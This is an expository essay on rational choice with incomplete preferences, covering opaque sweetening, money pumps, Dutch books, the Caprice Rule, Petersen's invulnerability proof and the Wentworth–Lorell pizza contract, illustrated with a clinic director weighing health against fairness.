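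This dispute also affects the choice between maximality and Levi's rule. Troffaes's argument against the safe bet assumes that a lottery is better if its average is better under every weighting or probability. A director who accepts Negative Dominance can deny that the lottery over A and B is better than C, and the argument then gives no reason to rule out C.

### A bonus in an unknown place

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a harder case, now known as opaque sweetening. Suppose a ministry tosses a fair coin to decide which of two envelopes holds plan A and which holds plan B. The director does not know how the coin landed. The ministry then adds five points of health to the plan in the left envelope, and the director must choose an envelope without opening either.

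| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A-plus (85, 20) | B (20, 80) |
| Tails | B-plus (25, 80) | A (80, 20) |

Hare argued for taking the sweetened option, which is the left envelope. It offers an even chance of A-plus or B-plus, and the right one offers an even chance of A or B. Under every weighting in the director's range, the left envelope's average score is between 1.5 and 3.5 points higher. But whether the coin landed heads or tails, the director can't rank the contents of one envelope against the other. The director therefore already knows that opening both would not produce a preference for the left one.

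Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that people cannot be rationally required to take an option when they are certain that it is not better than the alternative. Schoenfield concluded that an option can fail to be required even when every utility function in the set favors it, which would undermine the usual way of using such sets. That year, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield also argued that taking the unsweetened option is permissible.

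Ralf Bader replied in 2018 that people should compare the chances of good outcomes even when they cannot rank all the outcomes. This principle, stochastic dominance, favours the left envelope because A-plus improves on A, B-plus improves on B, and all four have the same probability. Transitivity supports the same conclusion. Without the bonus, the envelopes offer the same chances of A and B, so it is natural to be indifferent between them. The left envelope is better with the bonus than without it, so with the bonus it must also be better than the right one. However the coin lands, though, the director would not prefer the left envelope's contents to the right's, and in this sense the right envelope never does worse. Ryan Doody argued in 2019 that any plausible theory that forbids preferring one option to another that never does worse in this sense will violate transitivity.

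Negative Dominance does not forbid taking the left envelope, because it could contain A-plus, which the director prefers to A, a possible outcome of the right one. Lederman's theory includes stochastic dominance, so it agrees with the standard theory here. In "Share the Sugar" (2023), Christian Tarsney, Lederman and Dean Spears showed that Negative Dominance conflicts with a weak principle about giving some people better prospects while leaving everyone else's equally good, and used the conflict to argue against incomparability itself.

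The case for the left envelope seems stronger, especially for a public body that makes many such decisions. If a thousand clinics each took the left envelope, about 500 would get A-plus and 500 B-plus. If they all took the right one, about 500 would get A and 500 B. The ministry could easily rank those two results, even if no individual director could rank the contents of the two envelopes.

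## How money pumps and Dutch books work against a chooser with several values

When the director can't rank two plans, choosing between them once does little harm, because no available plan is better than the one the director picks. But a series of such choices can leave the clinic worse off than if the director had changed nothing, even though each choice looked acceptable.

### The dean and the three contracts

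The oldest money pump works on people whose preferences run in a circle. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to a 1955 article by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and Gustafsson retells it at the start of *Money-Pump Arguments*. In it, a dean has three contracts for a recruit: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers the more prestigious post when the pay differs by $500, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more.

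The recruit starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship. The recruit then pays $20 to move to the associate professorship, which is more prestigious for slightly less money, and another $20 to return to the full professorship for the same reason. The recruit now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

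The circle arises because the recruit lets prestige decide until the difference in pay is large, not because the recruit cares about both. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* describes a similar pattern in a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Participants compared gambles that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. A sizeable group preferred the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the two ends of the range. Psychologists still disagree about how much such answers reflect stable preferences and how much they reflect chance.

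With three values, a circle can arise without any threshold. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that circles are to be expected when people judge options by numerous criteria. For example, a circle can arise when someone prefers whichever option wins on two criteria out of three, like the earlier apartment hunter who compared location, rent and size. Starting in apartment 1, this person would pay to move to apartment 3, then to 2, and then back to 1. Each move improves two criteria, but the rule ignores how much the third gets worse.

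Nurmi finds the same cycle of preferences when three universities are compared by research, teaching and outside impact, and thinks such preferences can be quite reasonable. The money pump is a good reason to doubt this, if it still works on someone who knows which trades will be offered.

### When the victim can see it coming

The recruit in the story doesn't know what the dean will offer next. People can lose to a better-informed trader without being irrational, so in a fair test the victim knows the whole schedule of offers in advance, and the exploiter knows nothing that the victim doesn't.

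A recruit who knows the schedule can reason backwards from the last offer, where they would pay to swap the associate professorship for the full one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with the full professorship and $60 less, and they would rather stay with the assistant professorship. So they accept the first offer, refuse the second, and leave with a contract they prefer to the one they started with.

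The dean can get round this by changing the order of the offers, in what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump:

1. The recruit can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the meeting.
2. A recruit who refuses can take the associate professorship and end the meeting.
3. A recruit who refuses again chooses between the assistant and full professorships.

In the last choice, the recruit would take the assistant professorship. They prefer the associate professorship to that, so they would accept it at the second step. The first choice is therefore between paying $20 for the full professorship and ending up as an associate professor, so they pay. They could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing twice and then choosing it. If adding or subtracting the same sum from every option doesn't change the recruit's preferences, a longer series of offers can cost them more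 than a million dollars.

*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz, 2014) describes another money pump that works even on a victim with foresight. In this pump, the exploiter repeats any offer the victim refuses.

Some philosophers have tried to make the argument without trades. They argue that a recruit choosing from all three contracts at once would prefer another contract to whichever one they chose. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not determine what someone prefers when all three are available. This is a fair objection to the single-choice argument, but it doesn't stop the Upfront Money Pump, where each step reduces to a comparison of two contracts.

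### Trading A for B, and B for A-minus

The clinic director's preferences have gaps rather than circles, meaning that the director can't rank some pairs of options. The simplest pump for gaps is the pair of swaps described earlier, from A to B and then from B to A-minus, which together lose five points of health. Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to Chang. Even if the director knows from the start that a consultant will offer both swaps, the director might accept them.

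A pump is forcing if rationality requires the victim to go along at every step, as it does with the recruit in the Upfront Money Pump. This pump is not forcing, because the director could refuse either trade without acting against any preference. If the director accepts B and then stops, the consultant has only exchanged one plan for another, which may not be worth the effort. A director who tossed a fair coin at each offer would end up with A-minus one time in four.

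*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility, relies on this distinction. It points out that a director can remove even the chance of a loss by never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. A director who forgets which options were turned down is more likely to take a loss, and so is a clinic whose new director never heard about plan A.

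### From a possible loss to a forced one

Gustafsson argues that the director's gap is irrational even though the loss was avoidable. The first part of the argument has four premises:

- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Rational decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the chooser's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
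- Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on.
- Independence from future choices: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the chooser will actually do later.

Suppose the gap is rational. By unexploitability, it is irrational to make both trades, so by decomposition, at least one of them is irrational. By separability, the trade from B to A-minus is not irrational, because A is no longer available and the director has no preference between the remaining plans. The trade from A to B must therefore be irrational. By independence from future choices, it is irrational even if the director would have kept B.

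So far this only makes the director cautious. Someone who follows the argument refuses to swap A for B when the choice between B and A-minus comes next, and loses nothing. Gustafsson then uses this caution to build a forcing version, the Precaution Money Pump. The clinic again starts with A, and the director knows that the choices will be:

1. Accept A-minus, at (75, 20), or go on.
2. Accept a still worse version of A, at (70, 20), or go on.
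3. Accept B, at (20, 80), or go on.
4. Choose between A and a slightly worse version of B, at (20, 75).

At the fourth step, the director has a gap and might choose either plan. At the third step, going on could lead to the worse version of B and could not lead to anything the director prefers to B, so a cautious director takes B. The second step is then effectively a choice between (70, 20) and B, and the director might again choose either. At the first step, going on risks ending up at (70, 20) and offers nothing the director prefers to A-minus. The cautious director therefore accepts A-minus and loses five points of health, although the director could have gone on three times and then chosen A.

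The argument also requires that if the gap remains after a small loss of health in A, it also remains after some small loss of fairness in B. The director meets this condition, because the director's range of weights leaves all the relevant pairs unranked.

Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete, and his money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* therefore treats completeness as the point where the whole case for maximizing expected utility can fail.

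### Objections to the four premises

Rabinowicz's work suggests the best objection to unexploitability. Competent people can be exploited only when they decide on each offer separately. A director who compared complete courses of action at the start would never pick one that ended with A-minus when another ended with A. Rabinowicz, writing about circular preferences and probabilities, concludes that such arguments give conditional advice: people who decide piecemeal should have preferences that make this safe. If the same is true of gaps, the loss shows that gaps and piecemeal decisions are a bad combination, but not which to give up. This is less comforting for a limited decision-maker, who often cannot plan far ahead. Rabinowicz thinks the arguments have more force for choices spread over time, because it is harder to decide on them all together.

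Separability is the easiest of the four premises to reject. Gustafsson defends it by comparing plan A to a sunk cost, since the director cannot get A back once the clinic has B. But sunk costs mislead people by making them choose what they like less, as when someone sits through a dull film because they have paid for the ticket. A director who refuses A-minus because A was once available keeps B, which the director likes no less than A-minus, so the refusal goes against no preference.

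Rabinowicz's 2012 counterexample to rational decomposition, as Gustafsson reports it, uses a set of weights. With the clinic's numbers, B beats A if health has a weight of 0.3, and A-minus beats B if health has a weight of 0.7. Each trade is an improvement at some weight in the director's range, but no weight makes A-minus better than A. On this view, the two trades are irrational together, but neither is irrational alone. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the pair is useless if it never requires the director to refuse a particular trade. The director could answer by refusing the second trade because of the first, but this gives up separability instead of decomposition.

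Under independence from future choices, swapping A for B can be a mistake even if the clinic keeps B, in which case the swap is harmless. This is awkward, because whether the swap was a mistake seems to depend on what happens next. In 2016 Gustafsson held that it does, but he now thinks that the rationality of a choice can depend on what the chooser expects to do later, not on what they actually do. That is plausible in general, but the argument doesn't use the director's expectations, so it condemns even a director who is certain of keeping B. Gustafsson explains that this certainty would matter only if the director were rationally required to follow through, which separability rules out.

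The argument therefore depends heavily on separability. It is convincing for someone who must make each choice without regard to earlier ones, but much weaker for someone who can remember what they have turned down and act on it.

Gustafsson argues that a limited mind can have complete preferences without ranking every pair of options in advance. A calculator doesn't store every sum but has a short procedure for working out each one when asked, and a person likewise needs only a procedure for ranking options as they come up. This solves the problem of memory, but a director who has tried and failed to rank A and B has no such procedure. The threat of a money pump doesn't determine which weights to adopt, because putting A first would protect the clinic just as well as putting B first.

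### Bets on a hard winter

Money pumps exploit a chooser's preferences, while Dutch books exploit their degrees of belief. In Rabinowicz's account, a bet has a price and a stake, which is the amount it pays if won. If someone thinks $70 is a fair price to buy or sell a bet that pays $100, their degree of belief that the bet will win is 70 percent. This assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to them, which is reasonable for moderate sums.

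Suppose someone thinks a flood has a 30 percent chance and a drought has a 30 percent chance, but that the chance of one or the other is only 50 percent, although the two cannot both happen. A bookmaker sells this person two bets for $30 each, one that pays $100 if there is a flood and one that pays $100 if there is a drought. The bookmaker also buys a bet from them for $50 that pays $100 if either happens. The person has paid $60 and received $50, and they lose that $10 whatever happens. If there is a flood or a drought, they collect $100 and owe the bookmaker $100, and if there is neither, no bet pays.

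Having several values doesn't in itself expose a chooser to a Dutch book. *There are no coherence theorems* notes that Dutch book arguments constrain people's degrees of belief and not their preferences. A chooser is exposed when it uses different probabilities for different values. Suppose the clinic has a health team that puts the chance of a hard winter at 70 percent and a fairness team that puts it at 40 percent, and both can spend the clinic's money. An insurer sells the health team a contract that pays $100 in a hard winter for $69, and buys an identical contract from the fairness team for $41. Each team expects to gain, but the clinic loses $28 whatever the weather.

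If both teams used the same probability, the insurer could not guarantee the clinic a loss, however much the teams disagreed about health and fairness. A set of bets that always loses money also loses money on average, whatever the probabilities, so at least one of the bets must lose money on average, and both teams would refuse it. This assumes that each team tries to make as much money as possible on average. If the health team needed money more in a hard winter and the fairness team needed it more in a mild one, the clinic could suffer the same loss even though the teams agreed on how likely each winter was.

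A director who saw both contracts together would turn them down. As with money pumps, the exploiter needs the victim to judge each deal separately, which is a realistic danger for an organisation that gives each value its own department and budget.

In a passage that Levy quotes, the philosopher David Lewis thought the problem was that the victim holds two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction, not that the victim might meet a "sneaky Dutchman." The clinic, for example, values the same contract at both $70 and $40. Inconsistent prices like these can also be costly when nobody is trying to exploit them.

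### Losses without an exploiter

Suppose one hospital ward pays $500,000 for each life it saves, while another refuses treatments that would save a life for $50,000. If ten patients need the cheaper treatment, the hospital could cancel one expensive treatment and save ten people instead of one for the same money.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues from a similar example that a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows will act as if each life had the same price, even if the administrator cares nothing about money and would never put a price on a life. The price reflects the lives that the same money could save elsewhere. It need not be exact. If every accepted treatment costs less than $500,000 per life saved and every rejected one costs more than $600,000, any price in between fits the administrator's choices.

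The same reasoning applies to values that have no common unit. Suppose the clinic has two branches. At the north branch, the director gives up three points of fairness for each extra point of health. At the south branch, the director could gain a point of health for each point of fairness given up, but refuses. If the north branch gave up one point of health and the south branch gained two, fairness would rise by three points in the north and fall by two in the south. The clinic would then have one more point of each. If a point counts equally at both branches, no view about the relative importance of health and fairness could justify keeping the original choices.

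### The weights behind an efficient choice

The reason efficient choices fit consistent rates is geometrical. We can plot every result the clinic could achieve, with health on one axis and fairness on the other. If the set of these results is convex, meaning that the clinic can also achieve any mixture of two results in it, then we can draw a straight line through each undominated result so that the whole set lies on one side. The slope of this line gives a pair of weights, called supporting weights, at which no other achievable result has a higher total.

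In the earlier example of the clinic's 52 hours of staff time, each score was ten times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the achievable results fill a quarter of a circle. The line that touches the circle at (60, 40) corresponds to weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the director divides the hours equally, the scores are about (51, 51) and the corresponding weights are equal. A director who reached (60, 40) by instinct or after an argument with the staff would still be acting as if health had a weight of 0.6.

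The director can therefore look at the achievable results first, choose one, and work out the weights afterwards. Some organisations do set the weights beforehand. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, publishes "moral weights" for comparing programmes that achieve different things.

The trade-offs have to be consistent across everything the chooser adds together. If the clinic scored (60, 40) one year and (40, 60) the next, its two-year total would be (100, 100). Dividing the hours equally in both years would give a total of about (102, 102). The loss is small here, and changing priorities between the two years isn't a mistake if the director had good reason to do so.

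### An estimate from real programmes

In the 1990s, Tammy Tengs and John Graham tried to measure how much the United States was losing through inconsistent spending on safety and health. Tengs described the results in a report for the NCPA, a think tank. The researchers collected the costs and benefits of 185 programmes and asked experts how widely each was used. Together the programmes cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective programmes would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life. Tengs estimated that the difference amounted to around 60,000 lives a year.

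Screening and treating Black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of those babies went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved and was fully implemented. Moving $45,000 a year from these controls to the screening would have saved 192 years of life annually.

The estimate counts only years of life, and Tengs acknowledged that it leaves out other benefits, such as fewer injuries and less damage to nature. These benefits could explain some of the differences in cost between programmes. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, 1995) reports a median cost per year of life saved of $19,000 for medical programmes and $2.8 million for toxin control. People who value clean rivers for their own sake would accept a higher price for toxin control, but the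 other benefits of the phosphorus rules would have to be very large to justify their cost. The estimate also assumes that money can move freely between programmes, although no single decision-maker controlled both hospital budgets and the spending of private firms. It is better evidence of how large the possible gain was than of irrational choice by any particular person.

### Where consistent weights are not required

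The geometrical argument fails when the set of possible results is not convex. If the director must choose one of A, B and C and cannot mix them, no weighted sum selects the compromise plan, C.

Indivisible projects can cause the same problem in a hospital. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of an administrator who has $4 million left, cannot afford a $5 million project that would save 15 lives, and instead spends the money on saving eight lives at a higher price per life. The essay allows for such exceptions in budgets, but makes the general claim that anyone who does as well as possible must act as if they had consistent relative values. This claim is too strong if it means fixed rates of exchange. No fixed rate between health and fairness explains a director's choice of C, yet with C the clinic cannot get more of one without losing some of the other.

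## How a chooser with several values can avoid exploitation, and at what cost

The director who swapped plan A for B and then B for A-minus could have avoided the loss by refusing either trade. Several rules would have prevented the loss without requiring a utility function. They differ in how much the director must remember and foresee, and in how many good trades they block.

### A veto for each value

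The veto rule described earlier is the least demanding way to avoid exploitation. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, once defended a version of it by comparing the chooser to a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and the power to block any change. The clinic's committee would have one member for health and one for fairness. The health member would block the swap from A to B, so the clinic would never reach the second swap.

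*Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) describes Wentworth's earlier argument, in which the larger example was a financial market. He argued that nobody can exploit a market of traders who each maximize utility. He also argued that the market as a whole has no utility function, because the trades it accepts depend on its history.

The veto rule suits a director with little time, because it requires no memory of past offers and no forecast of future ones.

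Its drawback appears when the offers come in a different order. Suppose a consultant first offers B in exchange for A, then A-plus in exchange for B. Making both trades would gain the director five points of health and lose nothing. Philosophers call this a single-sweetening money pump, although nobody takes anything from the clinic. Under the veto rule, the director refuses the first trade because B is worse for health, and stays with A. Bewley's rule of inertia gives the same result, since B's total is lower than A's when health has a weight of 0.7.

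### Refusing anything worse than a past offer

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley suggests the more flexible policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this policy, the director may swap A for B but may not then swap B for A-minus.

That policy does not solve the sweetening case, because a director who keeps A has not turned down A-plus. Thornley therefore adds a forward-looking part and calls the combination the Caprice Rule. The director compares whole sequences of trades, discards any whose result is worse than another's, and may pick arbitrarily among the rest. In the sweetening case, the director can keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and get A-plus. The director discards the first option because A-plus is better than A, so the director takes B and may then keep it or swap it for A-plus.

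The Caprice Rule also prevents a loss in the four-step pump that Gustafsson designed to force one on cautious choosers. Comparing the pump's five possible results rules out all but A and B. The director refuses the first two offers, then either accepts B or continues and chooses A.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires the director to act against a preference. Suppose the director turned down A and must now choose between two other plans. The policy could conflict with the director's preference only if it ruled out the better of the two for being worse than A. But then both plans would be worse than A, so a director who had looked ahead would have kept A.

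This argument assumes that the director has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backwards from the last one. These are strong assumptions for a limited decision-maker. With just ten offers to accept or refuse, there are 1,024 possible sequences of choices. If the clinic gave up A for B and B's funding then unexpectedly collapsed, leaving only A-minus and something even worse, the policy would rule out both remaining options.

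### A proof that gaps need not cause losses

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved a more general result, partly to support Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps in designing AI systems that accept being shut down. Petersen calls choosers invulnerable if they never follow a plan that is worse than another available plan. This is a stronger condition than that nobody can force them into a loss, because it also rules out losses they merely might incur.

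Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts, which the director applies at each step. The first, strong maximality, removes every plan that is worse than another, and then any plan that the director treats as exactly equal to one already removed. If the director's preferences are transitive, this is the same as ordinary maximality. The second part drops any remaining plan that was worse than another remaining plan at an earlier step. It uses the past only to break ties, so it never requires the director to choose a less preferred plan.

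The proof needs only a weaker condition than full transitivity, which is that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is not better than the first. If the director knows every offer in advance, the rule then guarantees that no plan available at the start was better than the one the clinic ends with. This holds whether the director reconsiders the whole plan at every step or reasons backwards from the end.

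The guarantee extends to uncertain outcomes if the director's preferences stay the same and the director assigns precise probabilities. For a director who reconsiders at every step, it also requires that the chance of each event not depend on what the clinic plans to do afterwards. A director who reasons backwards does not need this extra condition, but Petersen shows that backward reasoning can still lead to a dominated result without the part of the rule that takes earlier comparisons into account.

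Refusing options because of past choices could gradually remove the director's freedom to choose between unranked plans. Petersen calls this loss trammelling. Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the director knows all the offers from the start, because every plan the director might be following was acceptable at the outset. In Petersen's example, a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in another direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which it will reach, but this doesn't show that it preferred that one.

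Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the first moment, since a chooser who has picked a plan then behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen answered that the same chooser might pick differently if offered the same options again. Someone who saw the director pick B over A-plus once, and A-plus over B another time, might conclude that the director was indifferent. They would then wrongly expect the director always to choose B-plus over A-plus. Wentworth's description fits how the director behaves while carrying out one plan, but Petersen is right that it does not describe the director's preferences.

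Some trammelling does occur when unexpected plans turn up. Suppose the clinic gave up A-plus for B, and someone then offers it A in exchange for B. The director has to refuse, even though A and B are unranked, because accepting would leave the clinic with something worse than the A-plus it gave up.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect. If the plans can be sorted into classes so that the director can compare any two plans in the same class but no two plans in different classes, then at least as many plans stay open as there are classes, however many choices the director makes. The clinic's five plans form three classes, where one contains the three versions of A, one contains only B, and one contains only C, so A-plus, B and C would all stay open.

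Adding one obviously bad plan makes this sorting impossible. A plan at (20, 20) is worse than both A and B, so the director can compare it with each of them, but still can't compare A with B. Another of Petersen's results still holds in this case. The director can choose freely among plans that are unranked against one another, as long as no other plan is better than any of them.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

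Thornley's policy was part of a wider argument about advanced AI. Many writers had cited "coherence theorems" as proof that anyone who does not maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated plan. Thornley examined these theorems and concluded that none of them proves this.

In the best-known representation theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an expected utility function can represent preferences exactly when they meet four standard conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem is not about dominated plans, and neither are the similar theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs.

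The complete class theorem comes closest. By this theorem, a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero chance. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to a director whose preferences have gaps.

Critics replied that a money pump could supply the missing assumption. They argued that a director with no preference between A and B will not object to swapping one for the other in whichever direction suits the exploiter. But a director who follows Thornley's policy objects when the second swap would lead to A-minus.

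The critics also objected that a rock cannot be dominated either, because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of a capable chooser that has gaps in its preferences and still avoids domination. The director seems to be one, since the director reliably picks A-plus over A and A over A-minus, never ends up with a plan worse than one that was available, and still does not rank A against B.

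A better reply is that under this policy the director no longer needs complete preferences, but does need to know the coming trades, reason backwards and keep to the policy. Thornley accepts this. He seems right about what the theorems prove, but the director might still do better to fill the gaps in their preferences.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell argue that choosers with gaps in their preferences would do better without those gaps. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, had persuaded Wentworth that the earlier defence of the veto rule was mistaken because it ignored contracts.

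In their example, the two of them share a pizza. They start with plain cheese and get three chances to swap their current topping for another, chosen at random. They swap only if both prefer the new topping. The table gives their utilities. The last two columns show how often they would end up with each topping, on average, over 64 evenings if every offer were equally likely to be any of the four toppings they didn't have.

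| Topping | Lorell's utility | Wentworth's utility | Evenings without a contract | Evenings with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Wentworth vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they miss some chances to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

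Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. They would then have a complete shared ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But this contract can be unfair. With the offers in the table, they would have anchovy on seven evenings instead of nine, and over the 64 evenings Wentworth would gain seven units of utility and Lorell only one. If they had many more chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni than from mushroom to anchovy, Lorell could lose.

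Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. Wentworth always gives up his veto, and a draw before each evening cancels Lorell's with probability two-thirds. They have anchovy as often as before. The only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom on three evenings, so each of them gains three units.

If Wentworth gives up his veto more often, he and Lorell get more anchovy, and if Lorell gives up his more often, they get less. Both effects are gradual, so some pair of probabilities for giving up the vetoes always leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged.

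The same method can work whenever a chooser prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third option. Wentworth and Lorell show that a utility function can represent preferences without this pattern. They conclude that choosers with such gaps have a reason to remove them, and will tend to become utility maximizers if they can make binding commitments.

In the clinic's case, mushroom corresponds to A, anchovy to B and pepperoni to A-plus. The argument holds even if the director does not know how much fairness is worth in health. Under a suitable contract, the clinic would get B as often as before and A-plus in some of the cases where it would otherwise have got A.

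### What the contract assumes

Thornley objects that the contract improves only on a short-sighted veto rule. A director who sees that B leads to A-plus will not keep A even without the contract, so the contract adds nothing. A short-sighted director may well keep A, but won't know about the missed chance and so has no reason to change.

The remaining case is a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted chooser. Thornley shows that even here a fixed preference between A and B may not help. Suppose B leads to A-plus half the time and A leads to B-plus the other half. A short-sighted chooser then takes the wrong first step half the time, whether it always picks A, always picks B or tosses a coin. If B leads to A-plus 60 percent of the time, always picking B reduces the mistakes to 40 percent. Giving the chooser foresight would remove them.

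Wentworth replied that people can look ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Suppose the director who accepts B has only an even chance of then being offered A-plus. Accepting B, and then A-plus if offered, gives average scores of (52.5, 50). With health weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the director cannot rank this gamble against keeping A, so Thornley's rule permits either.

Thornley points out that ranking one option above another whenever it might turn out better and cannot turn out worse leads in a circle. By that rule, B is better than a coin toss between B-minus and A-plus, which is better than A, which is better than a coin toss between A-minus and B-plus, which is better than B. This is a reply to the objection that keeping A is a mistake because the gamble leads either to A-plus, which is better than A, or to B, which is not worse.

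The contract argument still has some force if the director picks among the permitted plans at random. Tossing a coin between keeping A and taking B for good gives an even chance of A or B. Taking B, and then A-plus whenever possible, gives an even chance of B or A-plus, which is clearly better. The second plan is favoured by stochastic dominance, discussed for choosers with gaps in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025). The director can avoid the worse result by including coin tosses among the plans compared. This keeps the gap between A and B, but the director must evaluate the whole policy instead of picking arbitrarily at each step.

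Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses of their own argument:

- The members of the committee are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer or evolution sets their preferences beforehand, but it is odd for a single person.
- People sometimes want an option only for what they can exchange it for. If many vegetarians were offering sausage for mushroom, both friends would want mushroom, and would want it less as time ran out. The contract would then have to be a policy that changed with time and new information.
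- The friends must expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they might be able to use bets or insurance instead.

The last problem could affect a clinic with separate health and fairness teams, but it need not affect a single director with two values, who has only one set of expectations. The friends might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

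Wentworth and Lorell suggest a practical test. If a market has gaps of this kind, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. Most economists think that no single utility function describes real markets, so Wentworth and Lorell ask why nobody has become rich this way. One possible answer is that arranging the contracts would cost more than it would earn.

### Sticking to a plan

The director could also avoid losses by resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even when one would otherwise choose differently. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers six versions of this idea and rejects them all as defences against money pumps.

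Gustafsson's case is strongest against people with circular preferences. If the recruit in the dean's office plans to keep the full professorship, the recruit must turn down a contract they like better at the last step. Gustafsson argues that this is irrational because, by then, the plan no longer serves the recruit's aims. The recruit could adopt new preferences along with the plan, but would then be conceding that the old ones were the problem. Caring about having been pumped would not help the recruit either, since Gustafsson again treats the lost opportunity as a sunk cost.

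A director with gaps can use a milder version, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, and follow the plan unless they prefer not to. Gustafsson accepts that the approach would defeat the money-pump argument for completeness if rationality required it, but doesn't think rationality requires it. Suppose the director planned to keep A, and at the end must choose between A and a slightly worse version of B. They had passed over the worse version only because B was available. Now that B is unavailable, choosing the worse version does not seem irrational.

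This is a good reason to think that the director may abandon the plan. But the clinic avoids the loss if the director keeps to the plan, which never requires choosing a less preferred option. Gustafsson's reply matters more to whether gaps are rational than to whether they lead to losses.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, goes further and doubts that money pumps establish any general requirements of rationality. People with circular preferences can avoid a pump by acting against their preferences at a crucial moment or by changing them temporarily. Thoma argues that this may serve their more basic desires perfectly well, unless they also want their choices to be stable over time and across situations. A public clinic often has good reason to want this stability, since patients and staff need to know what to expect.

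### Comparing the costs

A director can keep track of every refused option without listing them all. If preferences are transitive, anything worse than A is also worse than A-plus, so a director who has turned down both needs to record only A-plus. A clinic that follows a plan can write down the plan instead. The main risk is that nobody consults the record, for example after a change of director.

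When past choices limit later ones, two clinics with the same values and options may also have to choose differently. A clinic that gave up A for B must refuse A-minus, while a clinic that started with B may accept it. This difference can look arbitrary to a patient who compares the two, but either choice would be permissible for a clinic with no history, and refusing keeps the first clinic from losing five points of health without gaining anything.

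Completing all preferences in advance avoids these problems, because a director with a full ranking can ignore the past. But building the ranking took 39 judgments for ten values in the earlier example, even when simple addition was legitimate. The director must also fill each gap in the ranking. To copy the pizza contract, the director would rank B below A-plus and above A. In a weighted sum, this would require a weight on health between 0.48 and 0.5. The director had no reason to choose so narrow a range, and the weight would affect every later decision, including many unrelated to these three plans.

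Whether guarding against exploitation is worthwhile depends partly on how common exploiters are, and there is little evidence about that. Gustafsson cites a 2016 paper by Arkes and colleagues for the finding that people do not let themselves be money pumped continuously. He points out that this does not justify preferences that can be pumped, because people who change their preferences to escape a pump seem to have accepted the argument against them. But it suggests that a typical victim would lose a small amount once or twice before noticing, which is a weak reason to adopt a complete set of weights.

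Missed improvements may be a bigger problem, because they can happen without an exploiter. A clinic can lose the chance of A-plus just because of the order in which offers arrive. The veto rule does not prevent this, and a director with no time to plan is most likely to use it. A director who can look even two steps ahead and keep a short record can usually do better without ranking A against B.

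## When several goals bring action to a halt

The veto rule blocks a larger share of changes as a clinic adds values, and a clinic with enough values may never change at all. Critics of giving businesses multiple goals have warned of a similar danger.

### Jensen's objection

In 2001 the economist Michael Jensen argued against giving managers several goals. In a passage that Ethiraj and Levinthal quote, he wrote that telling a manager to maximize profit, market share and growth at once leaves the manager "with no way to make a reasoned decision". Nobody can maximize two quantities at once unless both rank the options in the same way. Profit in dollars and profit in euros rank a shop's possible prices the same way, but the most profitable price rarely wins the most customers.

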